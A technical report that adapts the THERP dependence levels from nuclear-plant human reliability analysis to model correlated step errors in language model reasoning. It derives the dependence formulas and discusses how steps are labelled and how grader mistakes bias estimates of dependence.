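# Using THERP dependence levels to model correlated step errors in language model procedures

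## Human reliability analysis and errors in multi-step language model work

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how often people make mistakes in technical work and how often those mistakes disable the system they are working on. It grew out of nuclear weapons work at Sandia National Laboratories and later spread to nuclear power plants. THERP grades dependence, the tendency of one failure to make the next more likely, in five levels from zero to complete. Large language models now also carry out jobs with many steps, where one mistake may make another more likely. The five levels were built for plant operators, and it is an open question whether they describe language model errors of this kind.

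THERP is a method of human reliability analysis, a field that mostly serves probabilistic risk assessment. In these assessments, engineers list the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the chance of each. To do this, they need failure rates for the people who switch on pumps as well as for the pumps. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, describe the aim as treating human actions like components of the system and finding the errors that could significantly change its condition. The standard manual, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, is also meant to help its users spot equipment, procedures and plant policies that invite error.

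Sandia began studying human reliability in the early 1950s. Alan Swain presented the acronym THERP at a conference in November 1962, for a method he had developed with a colleague named Rook. Analysts later applied the method to power plants in the Reactor Safety Study, a US government risk assessment of the 1970s. This history comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), the draft of the manual that Sandia finished in 1983.

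### From a job to an event tree

An analyst who uses THERP visits the plant, has operators talk through the job and splits it into tasks, each a stretch of activity that the operator sees as one unit. For each task, the analyst lists the likely errors, which may be omissions, where the operator skips the task, or commissions, where the operator does it wrongly, for instance by picking the wrong switch.

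The analyst then assigns each error a probability from the handbook's tables. Bell and Swain use 0.01 for skipping a step in a long written procedure without tick boxes, 0.006 for misreading a chart recorder and 0.001 for misreading a digital display. The analyst adjusts these figures for performance shaping factors, conditions such as stress or bad labelling that make errors more or less likely.

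All three numbers are rough estimates with an error factor of 3, so a nominal 0.01 stands for a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. Swain and Guttmann had few measurements from real plants, and they say that much of the handbook is their own judgement as experimental psychologists.

The tasks go onto an event tree, a diagram that forks at each task, with success to the left and failure to the right. Every fork after the first carries conditional probabilities: the chance of success or failure at this task, given what happened at the tasks above it. The two branches of a fork always add up to 1. To get the probability of any path through the tree, the analyst multiplies the figures along it. For two tasks, A and B, the path on which both fail has the probability

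P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed).

One of Bell and Swain's trees covers the jobs outside the control room after a small reactor coolant leak. The control room operator has to order the work, and a second operator has to check one valve, check or open a group of others, and isolate the pump rooms. Each of these four tasks has a 0.01 chance of omission. Before any adjustment, the chance that all four get done is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so the failure rate is about 3.9%. Bell and Swain follow only the path on which everything goes right, because a single omission counts as failure. They adjust for dependence in a separate, later stage of the analysis.

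### Why two safeguards can fail together

Multiplying the probabilities along a path is valid as long as each one is conditional on the outcomes before it. The result can be wrong if an analyst uses the basic error probability of task B at the second fork, because that figure ignores the outcome of task A.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with two valves that an operator must reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, so it fails only when the operator forgets both. If the chance of forgetting each valve is 0.01 and the two errors are independent, the chance of forgetting both is 0.01 times 0.01, or one failure in 10,000 jobs. But the valves sit next to each other, and in this example an operator who forgets the first is certain to forget the second. The system therefore fails once in 100 jobs, 100 times as often as the estimate that assumes independence.

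| State after the job | Independent tasks | Completely dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves open | 0.9801 | 0.99 |
| One open, one shut | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Both shut | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The bottom row comes from Swain and Guttmann, and the rest is calculated from the same error rate of 0.01. The top row shows that a system needing both valves open would fail in 1.99% of jobs if the tasks were independent, but in only 1% if they were completely dependent. So, if each task's individual error rate stays the same, assuming independence underestimates how often a system with backups fails and slightly overestimates failures in a chain where every step must succeed.

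Checking work raises the same problem as the spare valve. If one person does a task and an equally reliable person checks it, the analyst can square the error probability only if their errors are independent, which Swain and Guttmann consider most unusual. They also think a checker is unlikely to miss every error, so the intermediate levels of dependence cover the wide range between those extremes. The levels are a fallback, and when there are records of both tasks being done many times, Swain and Guttmann would rather the analyst count how often the second task fails after the first fails, and how often it fails after the first succeeds.

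### Multi-step work by a language model

A language model reads a stretch of text, called its context, and continues it a small piece at a time. In multi-step work, the output of each step joins the context before the next step begins. A step may be a line of written reasoning, part of what researchers call a chain of thought, or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a search or a calculation, and the surrounding software adds the result to the context. The full record of one run is called a trajectory.

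*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that books a flight. The model checks each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, applies any discounts and then chooses. At every step, it fetches some information and combines it with what it already has.

Such a record fits easily on an event tree, with one fork per step. It is harder to assign probabilities to the branches that follow a wrong step. Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) argue in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, a preprint about a database of nuclear plant events, that dependence between human actions comes largely from mindset. They say that, as a rule, an earlier task cannot affect an operator who does not know about it. A language model is rarely in that position, because every earlier error stays in the text from which it produces its next step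 unless the software trims the context. This makes dependence between the model's errors possible but does not show that it occurs.

The simplest way to estimate the reliability of this kind of work leaves dependence out. If every step fails with probability p, regardless of what came before, the chance that all n steps succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, a procedure of 10 steps comes out right about 90% of the time, and a procedure of 100 steps about 37% of the time (arithmetic). People often apply this formula to language models, usually to argue that small errors compound until long tasks become hopeless. Sinha and colleagues, whose assumptions resemble those of a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, point out that it also works in the other direction. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is roughly

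ln(s) / ln(1 − p).

Here p is the error probability of a step, whereas in the paper it is the step's accuracy. If p drops from 1% to 0.1%, the task length at which half of attempts succeed grows from 69 steps to 693 (calculated here).

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these conditions only for illustration, and their own measurements contradict the constant rate. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, had to answer without written reasoning, it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce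 that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

Dependence on earlier errors cannot explain when the first error occurs, because no error precedes it. The probability of completing n steps without error is (1 − p)ⁿ provided only that each step has error rate p when all earlier steps have succeeded. Dependence on earlier errors does affect how many errors a failed run contains and whether a later check in the same context is likely to catch them.

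### Three ways errors can be linked

Errors may cluster in a trajectory for more than one reason, and a single run can contain all the kinds described here.

An earlier error may itself cause a later one (causal dependence). Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then gets 6 × 9 wrong, although it would have got 6 × 9 right had the previous line been correct. The second calculation doesn't use the first result, so the mere presence of the first error caused the second. This corresponds to what Swain and Guttmann call direct dependence. One of their examples is an operator whose failure on one task causes extreme anxiety during the next. For language models, researchers have proposed self-conditioning and snowballing, in which a model's own errors or false statements lead to more of them.

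A step can also be wrong only because it uses an earlier wrong value. Suppose a model adds 17 and 5, gets 23, and doubles it to 46. The addition is a fresh error, a step done wrongly given what the model had before it. The 46 is an inherited error, because the model doubled correctly but started from the wrong number. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of fresh errors, copying 2/5 from the context as 3/5 and drawing an invalid conclusion. According to its abstract, early errors often carry through and undermine the final answer, and checkers built on language models often miss the resulting errors. One remedy, from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification* (2025), is to link each step to the earlier steps it uses, so that a checker can trace an accumulated error back to the faulty premise.

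Inherited errors can distort measurements of dependence. If a model wrongly gets 23 in one step and correctly calculates 46 from it in the next, a grader who marks both answers wrong will count two failures instead of one, and may conclude that the first made the second more likely.

Finally, two steps may share a cause. A model that is bad at multiplying four-digit numbers gets two unrelated four-digit products wrong, and would have got the second wrong even if it had got the first right. Swain and Guttmann's example of a common cause is stress, which tends to raise the error rate on every task. They saw little practical use in separating common-cause dependence from direct dependence. They argued that in human performance almost all dependence is common cause in one sense, since a first error usually affects the next task through the person's reaction to it. They assessed both kinds together.

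Whaley and colleagues define dependency more strictly. They record a shared factor, but no dependency, when several errors stem from the same performance shaping factor and are otherwise unrelated. Their rule suits language models better because the two cases need different remedies. Correcting an early slip before the model continues will help if that slip causes later ones, but not if the errors occur because the model cannot multiply.

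### Existing work across the two fields

THERP's dependence model is widely used for human operators, and according to Whaley and colleagues it also underlies the dependence calculations in later methods such as SPAR-H. A search found no published work that applies THERP's dependence levels to the steps of a language model. Some researchers have instead applied language models to human reliability analysis. *KRAIL* (2024) proposes using them to estimate human error probabilities, and *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses them to simulate teams of operators.

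*TEAM-SimHRA* also criticizes established human reliability methods for treating performance shaping factors as fixed multipliers on a nominal error rate, although real conditions interact and change during an event. This matters for applying the methods to software, because a language model's context changes at every step. The newer dependency model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, comes closer to this situation because it addresses how the failure of a first action changes the context of later actions.

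Swain and Guttmann started from observation, holding that "the psychology must be sound", and then chose convenient equations that fitted their beliefs about operators. Those beliefs concern people who get anxious, share a control room and walk past valves, and very little of that applies to a language model. The equations can still be tried on language model procedures, but justifying them requires evidence from recorded runs.

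## The five dependence levels and their formulas

To fill in the second fork of an event tree, an analyst needs the chance of failing task B after failing task A and the chance of failing B after getting A right. THERP derives both from the basic error probability p of task B and the level of dependence between the two tasks. The analyst finds p in the handbook's tables and chooses the level by judgement.

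### The error rate after an error

Dependence between two tasks is a continuum, from full independence to certain failure of the second task if the first fails. Placing a pair of tasks exactly on that scale is hard, so Swain and Guttmann reduced it to five levels. Each level has its own formula for the probability of failing a task after failing the previous one. The last three columns of the table show results calculated from these formulas for three values of p.

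| Level | Error probability after an error | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.0595 | 0.335 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.4 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.5005 | 0.505 | 0.65 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas have more in common than their layout suggests. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single expression. With d for the degree of dependence, it is

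p + d(1 − p).

The term 1 − p is the gap between the basic error probability p and certain failure, and d is the fraction of that gap added to p after the earlier error. The value of d is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high, and 1 for complete dependence. For low dependence, the formula p + (1 − p)/20 simplifies to (1 + 19p)/20.

When p is small, it has little effect on the error rate after a previous error. Under low dependence, raising p tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, increases that rate only from 0.051 to 0.0595. The choice of dependence level matters far more. At p = 0.01, choosing moderate instead of low dependence multiplies the estimate by 2.5, and choosing high instead of moderate multiplies it by 3.3.

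Bell and Swain therefore let analysts replace the three middle formulas with the round numbers 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5, provided that p is no greater than 0.01. Even at that limit, 0.05 is 16% below the exact value for low dependence. At p = 0.3 the shortcut fails, because an error rate of 0.05 after an error would be lower than the basic rate. Language model steps can easily exceed the 0.01 limit. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, an error rate of about 4.5% per turn would match Qwen3-32B's results, so the full formulas are needed for such figures.

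The level names are also a poor guide to how many times likelier an error becomes. The low-dependence formula multiplies the error rate by about 51 when p is 0.001, by 6 when p is 0.01 and by only 1.1 when p is 0.3. Low dependence would therefore have a large effect on a model that rarely errs, but would be hard to notice on a task where the model fails three times in ten.

### Where the five values came from

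Yang and Park report that Swain and Guttmann assigned the values of d without a documented technical basis and recommended in their handbook revising them as data became available. Analysts kept using the equations unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park have made a preliminary attempt to estimate d from the errors of student operators on a plant simulator.

In the 1980 draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann call their models and error probabilities hypotheses and write, "we hope that others will verify our speculations". The draft gives a rationale for the positions of the five points. It includes no point between high and complete dependence because an extra level there would barely change the estimated chance that both tasks fail. At p = 0.01, moving from high to complete dependence roughly doubles that chance, whereas moving from zero to high multiplies it by about 50 (calculated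 from the formulas). This is a sensible reason to leave the upper half of the scale empty, but it is not evidence that any real pair of tasks has a dependence of 1/7 or 1/2.

The scale starts at zero because Swain and Guttmann left out negative dependence, in which failing one task makes failure at the next less likely. People often take extra care after a mistake, and success can make them overconfident. Swain and Guttmann knew this but considered such cases rare in nuclear plants, where staff usually cooperate.

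The same expression allows negative values of d, but only small ones when errors are rare. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so d cannot fall below −p/(1 − p). A model that never made two errors in a row would be at this minimum, which is about −0.01 when p is 0.01.

The five values do not come from data, so researchers studying a language model have little reason to prefer 1/7 to 0.1 or 0.2. The general expression is the more useful part of the scheme because d can take any value the records support.

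### The error rate after a success

Analysts usually want to know one of two things: the chance that at least one safeguard works, or the chance that every task goes right. For the first they need the path on which all tasks fail, and for the second the path on which all succeed. Swain and Guttmann model dependence on both paths. The success formulas have the same form as the failure formulas, with the basic success probability 1 − p in place of p, so the probability of a success after a success is

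d + (1 − d)(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and high dependence, this gives 0.995, compared with 0.99 for independent tasks.

Both sets of formulas follow from a simple model. With probability d, the second task repeats the outcome of the first. Otherwise, it fails with probability p, as it would alone. After a failure, the second task therefore fails with probability d + (1 − d)p, which equals p + d(1 − p). After a success, it succeeds with probability d + (1 − d)(1 − p).

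The two branches of a fork add up to 1, so the error rate after a success is

1 − d − (1 − d)(1 − p) = p(1 − d).

Subtracting this from the error rate after an error gives

p + d(1 − p) − p(1 − d) = d.

The degree of dependence, d, is therefore the error rate after an error minus the error rate after a success. Suppose a model gets 8% of steps wrong after an error and 2% wrong after a success. Then d is 0.06, slightly above THERP's low level, and the basic error probability is 0.02/(1 − 0.06), or about 2.1%.

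In this model p lies between the two observed error rates. The lower one, the rate in a run with no errors so far, is p(1 − d), which is half of p under high dependence. Anyone who measures errors only after correct steps and enters the result as p will therefore apply the factor (1 − d) twice.

The derivation uses the same d after errors and after successes. Bell and Swain warn that the dependence level on the success path may differ from the level on the failure path. This could well matter for language models, because self-conditioning concerns how a model's errors affect its later work and does not imply that a correct step makes the next one more likely to be correct than usual.

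An analyst could represent that by keeping the error rate after a success at p and raising it only after an error. The difference between the two rates is d(1 − p), which is nearly d when errors are rare but 30% less than d when p is 0.3. The average error rate also rises. With p = 0.01 and high dependence after errors only, the long-run error rate works out to about 2%, twice p.

### Many steps in a row

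The formulas apply to one pair of tasks. The simplest way to extend them to a procedure of n steps is to assume that p and d stay the same and that each step's chance of error depends only on whether the previous step was right or wrong. The procedure is then a two-state Markov chain, with "right" and "wrong" as the states.

| Present step | Next step wrong | Next step right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | p + d(1 − p) | (1 − d)(1 − p) |
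| Right | p(1 − d) | 1 − p(1 − d) |

If the first step fails with probability p, so does the second, because

p × [p + d(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × p(1 − d) = p.

The same holds for every later step. This kind of dependence leaves the average number of errors unchanged but clusters them, so some runs contain several errors and more runs contain none.

The parameter d is also the correlation between errors in neighbouring steps. If a wrong step is coded as 1 and a right one as 0, each step has variance p(1 − p). The probability that two neighbouring steps are both wrong is p[p + d(1 − p)]. Subtracting p², the value for independent steps, gives their covariance, d × p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of d.

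For steps further apart, suppose that some step has error probability r, given what has happened so far. The next step then has error probability p + d(r − p), so the distance from the basic rate shrinks by a factor of d with every step. Immediately after a known error, r is 1. The error probability j steps later is therefore

p + dʲ(1 − p),

and the correlation between steps j places apart is dʲ. With p = 0.01, the effect of a single error dies away as follows (arithmetic).

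| Steps after the error | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0595 | 0.151 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.030 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.013 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

An error's influence on later steps fades quickly because a single correct step removes the influence of every error before it. Under low dependence, almost none of that influence remains after two steps. Even under high dependence, an unbroken series of errors lasts only two steps on average.

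That may be the weakest part of the analogy with language models. A wrong line usually stays in the context even after the model writes a correct line below it, and it can keep influencing later steps. If it does, errors three steps apart will have a correlation greater than d³. A researcher can detect this longer memory in recorded runs by comparing errors in steps that aren't adjacent.

An error may depend on an earlier step other than the one immediately before it. Whaley and colleagues describe operators who pursue two activities in parallel, so that an unrelated error falls between two connected ones. Their analysts look for dependence within each activity, regardless of how the two interleave, and use a grid that pairs every error with every later one. The same precaution makes sense for a model that alternates between repairing a program and writing its documentation, for example,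 because the previous step in the trajectory may belong to the other job.

Real procedures rarely have the same p at every step. If the previous step has an overall error rate of q, the next step has an overall error rate of p + d(q − p). The error rate after an error is still higher than the rate after a success by d, but d no longer exactly equals the correlation.

### Complete dependence and the largest possible overlap

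Recorded failure rates can rule out complete dependence between two tasks, A and B. Two tasks cannot both fail more often than either of them fails, so if B fails less often than A, some of A's failures must occur without a failure of B. The probability that B fails after A has failed can then be no greater than

P(B fails) / P(A fails).

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, work through a case where the first event has probability 0.7 and the second has probability 0.04. The second event can follow the first at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the time. THERP's complete dependence would make it 100%, and even the formula for low dependence gives 8.8% (calculated here), which is above the limit. Complete dependence is possible only when the second event is at least as likely as the first.

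Their comparison mistakenly sets joint probabilities against conditional ones. They give THERP's range in this example as 0.028 to 0.7 and the range allowed by probability theory as 0 to 0.057. Their version of the THERP equations multiplies by the probability of the first event, so the first range is for the probability that both events occur. The second range is for the probability of the second event given the first. As a conditional probability, THERP's range is 0.04 to 1, so its upper limit still exceeds the 0.057 that probability theory allows.

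Much of the conflict comes from using one symbol for two quantities. In THERP, p is the probability of error without influence from earlier tasks, whereas Herberger and Boring use it for the overall probability of the second event. If the first task fails 70% of the time and complete dependence holds, the second task will also fail 70% of the time, however small its p, and this is consistent with probability theory. An impossible result appears only when someone enters an overall failure rate from records into the formula as p.

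With a language model, it would be easy to mistake a step's overall failure rate for p. If a hard step fails in 30% of runs and the next step fails in 1% of the same runs, the next step can fail after at most 3.3% of the hard step's failures. Low dependence would require 5.95%, so it is impossible. If the 1% came from a separate test, in which the model attempted the later step with everything before it correct, it could serve as an estimate of p, and any level of dependence would be possible.

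Herberger and Boring would measure dependence against the attainable maximum instead, with high dependence halfway between independence and that maximum.

### How analysts choose a level

Analysts can usually tell when two tasks are unrelated or when failure on one makes failure on the other certain. Swain and Guttmann admit that they have no set rules for the levels in between and rely on the analyst's experience. In Bell and Swain's procedure, the analyst decides whether there is any dependence and, if so, whether it is complete. If it is not complete, the analyst assigns low dependence to a pair that seems much closer to independence, high dependence to a pair that falls just short of complete dependence, and moderate dependence to a pair that they cannot judge to be either.

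Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how often the tasks will behave as if they were completely dependent and take the nearest level. This matches the reading of d as the share of occasions on which the second outcome repeats the first. Bell and Swain's illustration confuses the success and failure paths. Their example of high dependence is a task that succeeds half the time after an earlier task has succeeded. Under the formulas for high dependence, when p is 0.01 or less, a success follows a success at least 99% of the time, and a failure follows a failure about half the time.

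Bell and Swain's analysis of the small coolant leak is a better guide. One operator works at the control panels while another directs a junior colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain judge that the operator on the telephone will mostly rely on the one at the panels but will catch about half of that person's errors, so they assign high dependence. After an adjustment for stress, the operator at the panels has a 0.02 chance of skipping a typical step. The chance that the operator on the telephone misses the omission is (1 + 0.02)/2, or 0.51, so the chance of an uncorrected omission is 0.02 × 0.51, or 0.0102. If the operators were independent, it would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004.

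The level can also depend on the type of error. In the same analysis, an operator has to adjust four similar valve switches. Bell and Swain assume complete dependence for omissions, so an operator who forgets one switch forgets all four. But they consider choosing the wrong switch likely only for the fourth, which has a similar-looking switch beside it.

Yang and Park list functional relation, physical closeness and closeness in time among the factors that guide the choice of dependence level. Whaley and colleagues reproduce a table from SPAR-H that bases the level on four conditions: the same crew, little time between the actions, the same location, and no additional cues. A crew that is performing badly may continue to do so. When little time passes, the consequences of an error may not be visible yet, and a crew that stays in one place has no new surroundings that might prompt it to check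 again. New cues, such as an instrument reading or a remark from a colleague, lower dependence because they can reveal the error before it leads to another.

Whaley and colleagues warn against applying these conditions mechanically. Two actions by the same people, in the same room and minutes apart, can be independent if they belong to unrelated tasks. Different crews may also repeat an error years apart because they share a mistaken belief about the plant. In their experience, analysts often calculate a level without first asking whether there is any reason to expect dependence, which inflates the error probabilities.

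### Possible counterparts for a language model

Some of these questions have rough equivalents in model procedures. The table below is a proposal, and no study has validated it. In its last column, "weights" are the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it continues a text.

| Question about operators | Why it matters | Possible question about model steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same person or crew do both tasks? | Poor performance or a wrong belief may carry over | Do the same weights produce both steps? |
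| Are the tasks close in time and place? | Little happens in between to prompt a fresh look | Is the earlier error still in the context? |
| Do the tasks have related functions? | The operator may treat them as one unit | Do both steps use the same intermediate value? |
| Are there new cues before the second task? | New information can expose the error | Does external evidence, such as a test result, arrive in between? |

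A yes to any of the first three questions would be a reason to expect more dependence, and a yes to the last would be a reason to expect less. The table does not map the answers to one of the five levels. Such a mapping would require recorded runs in which each condition varies, and the size of the effects could differ between models or tasks.

The question about weights is of little use within a single run, because one model normally produces every step, so the answer is yes. It becomes informative when a second model checks the work. The question about context is easier to answer than its human equivalent, because anyone with the trajectory and the software's rules for trimming it can see which text was in the model's context.

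A shared intermediate value needs more care, because counting inherited errors as failures would inflate d.

New evidence reduces dependence only if it bears on the original mistake. If a model adds 17 and 5 and gets 23, repeating the addition on a calculator gives 22 and reveals the error, whereas using the calculator to double 23 gives 46 and leaves the error undetected.

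## Deciding what counts as a step error

An estimate of d compares the error rate after an error with the error rate after a success, and both rates depend on which steps the researcher marks as wrong. When each step builds on the one before, the marking rule alone can move the estimate from one end of THERP's scale to the other.

Suppose a model has to keep a running total of 4, 7, 5, 9, 3 and 6, and slips at step 2.

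| Step | Number added | Model's total | True total | Does it match the true total? | Is the addition right, given the previous total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 11 | No | No |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 16 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 25 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 29 | 28 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 35 | 34 | No | Yes |

Steps 2 to 6 are all wrong when compared with the true totals, and this looks like complete dependence. But step 2 is the only error if the researcher checks only whether the model added each new number correctly to its previous total.

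The two ways of scoring steps also give different results over many runs. Suppose a model gets 1% of additions wrong, regardless of earlier errors, ignoring the rare errors that cancel out. If each step is scored against the true total, the error rate is 100% after a wrong total and 1% after a right one, so d is 0.99. If each step is scored on its own addition, the error rate is 1% in both cases and d is 0. Scoring against the true totals also makes accuracy appear to decline, because the share of wrong totals grows from 1% at step 1 to 5.9% at step 6. It also produces error rates that fit the THERP formulas only if the basic error probability p is 1, although the model gets only 1% of additions wrong. All these figures are calculated from the assumed 1% error rate.

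Comparing with the true total can also hide errors. If the model makes another error at step 5 and writes 26 + 3 = 28, its total matches the true one, and a researcher using that rule would record a success.

Dependence in THERP concerns the chance of doing the next task wrongly, so a step counts as an error when its addition is wrong. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy this way, scoring each update whether or not the previous total was right. Measuring how often the final answer is correct still requires the true totals.

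### Labelling the steps of a run

A single verdict of right or wrong cannot hold all of this. It is safer to answer four separate questions about every step.

| Question | Example of a yes | Use in estimating d |
|---|---|---|
| Can the grader score the step? | The line contains a readable total | Use a pair of steps only if the answer is yes for both |
| Is the step wrong, given its inputs? | 4 + 7 = 12 | Count it as an error |
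| Does the step use an earlier wrong value? | 12 + 5 = 17 | Record it, but do not count it as an error |
| Does the step correct an earlier value? | "The second total should be 11", followed by the right total | Record it, but do not count it as an error |

The answers can overlap. A model that writes 12 + 5 = 18 has used a wrong value and also made a new arithmetic error.

The researcher first has to define a step. Some tasks have a format that sets the steps, such as one addition per message, but free-form reasoning has no such boundaries. For *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings, used a language model to split them into steps, and told the graders not to split them again.

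The size of the steps affects d. If each sentence counts as a step, one mistake that stretches over two sentences can become two neighbouring errors, which raises d. Larger steps tend to lower d. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.5, joining the steps in pairs, and counting a pair as wrong if either step is wrong, lowers d to 0.33 (arithmetic). The researcher should therefore choose the unit before looking at the errors and use the same one in all runs.

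A step's inputs are everything in the model's context at that point, including its own earlier output. In the running total example, the original numbers are still in the context at step 3, so the model could have started again from 4 and found its mistake. Whether it should have done so depends on the instructions. If the instructions are to add each number to the previous total, 12 + 5 = 17 is correct work on a wrong value. If they are to recheck the total every time, skipping the check is a new error.

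Zhao and colleagues use a different rule. They mark a step wrong if it adopts an earlier error as a fact or reinforces a mistaken line of reasoning, but they do not mark a sound step wrong merely because an earlier one was. Under that rule, 12 + 5 = 17 would probably count as an error. The rule suits a benchmark for graders, which should flag any claim that rests on a mistake. But 41% of the steps in the collection are wrong under this rule, and an estimate of d from the same labels would mix inherited errors with new ones.

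Many data sets avoid the difficulty of labeling steps after an error by stopping at the first one. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first mistake, because correct arithmetic on a corrupted expression has no clear label. Such data show when first errors occur, but they cannot be used to estimate d because they contain no steps that follow an error.

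Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues keep the later steps in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025). They find each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Then they check the step's arithmetic by itself and its logic against the premises. A step that fails either check is a native error, their term for a fresh error. A step that passes both but has a wrong premise is an accumulation error, their term for an inherited error. Their scheme allows only one label per step, so it would label 12 + 5 = 18 a native error and not record that the step also had a wrong input.

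Corrections should be recorded separately because a grader that checks only the addition will mistake them for errors. Suppose that at step 3 the model notices its earlier slip and writes the true total, 16. Its previous total was 12, and 12 + 5 is not 16, so the grader would record a second error right after the first. The run would then appear to show dependence, even though the model had repaired its work. If the model writes only the number, the researcher can't tell a correction from a lucky slip and should calculate d both ways, counting the step once as a correction and once as an error. Models that include a repair probability also need corrections recorded separately.

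Steps that the grader cannot score, such as garbled lines, count as neither errors nor successes. If step 4 is unscorable, leaving it out removes two pairs (steps 3 and 4, and steps 4 and 5) and does not make steps 3 and 5 adjacent. The number of unscorable steps that come straight after an error is worth reporting, because if a model's output tends to become unscorable after a mistake, leaving those steps out will make d too small.

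### Separating fresh and inherited errors with ARES

Labeling steps by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second language model as the grader. You et al. designed Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES) to grade reasoning chains in which early errors carry into later steps.

They distinguish three kinds of unsound step, and their example of the miscopied fraction contains all three. The problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the model writes 3/5, which is an ungrounded step because it contradicts the given information. The model then derives 5x = 9x − 20, which is an invalid step because using 3/5 should give 9x − 21 on the right-hand side. Last, it correctly solves its own equation and gets x = 5, which is a propagated error because the equation was already wrong. In this report's terms, the run contains two fresh errors followed by an inherited one.

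ARES starts from the facts given in the problem and goes through the model's steps in order. At each step, a language model estimates the probability that the claims accepted so far support the new one. ARES accepts the new claim with that probability, so a claim rated 0.8 becomes a premise for later steps in about 80% of passes. A step's final score is its average rating over many passes. For a chain of ten steps, 265 passes bring all ten scores within 0.1 of their exact values with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee covers only sampling error, and more passes will not help if the language model's estimates of whether one claim supports another are poor.

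In one test, the chains are supposed to derive symbols from one another using a list of permitted rules. One chain derives SG from AZ using a rule that is not on the list, then derives C6 from SG using a permitted one. A simpler grader, which takes all earlier claims as premises, gives the C6 step a score of 1. ARES gives it 0 because it has already rejected SG.

The simpler grader's answer is the right one for measuring dependence, because the C6 step contains no new mistake. ARES alone does not separate fresh errors from inherited ones. If it worked perfectly, it would reject steps 2 to 6 of the running total. The two graders could be combined to separate these errors, with a step that both reject counted as a fresh error and a step that only ARES rejects counted as an inherited one. You et al. compared the graders with each other but did not combine them, so how well the combination works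 is unknown.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES scored a macro-F1 of 0.90 on the rule-based chains, where 1 is perfect, and the simpler grader scored 0.49. On two established benchmarks, ARES led only slightly, with 0.64 against 0.60 and 0.71 against 0.70. You et al. attribute the smaller gap to the benchmarks' natural data, in which errors carry through to later steps less often and annotators do not always mark the ones that do.

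### How grading mistakes change the estimate

Random grading mistakes lower the estimate of d. Suppose p is 0.01 and d is 0.5, and the grader misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. Because most steps are correct, about 86% of the flags are false alarms. The estimate of d then works out to about 0.05, so high dependence would be mistaken for low dependence.

Missed errors alone distort the estimate less. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a recurring bias among step graders towards accepting flawed solutions. A grader that missed half of all errors at random and raised no false alarms would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25.

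Grading mistakes that cluster can make step errors look dependent when they are not. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's grades with human labels on PRM800K, a large collection of worked mathematics solutions. GPT-5-mini was too strict, and it became stricter towards the end of a solution (the correlation between a step's position and the grading error was −0.25). Suppose a model makes no errors, but its grader wrongly flags 2% of steps in the first half of each run and 14% in the second half. In long runs, the estimate of d would work out to about 0.05, which is THERP's low dependence level.

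An unusual solution method may have a similar effect. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked three open models to grade solutions to simple linear equations. The models wrongly rejected 2% to 8% of correct solutions in the standard form, but 76% to 85% of those that took a valid detour, such as doubling both sides first. On the set with detours, which also included faulty solutions, the models correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 14% to 24% of cases. A model that takes a detour may stay on it for several steps, and a grader with this weakness could flag all of them as errors.

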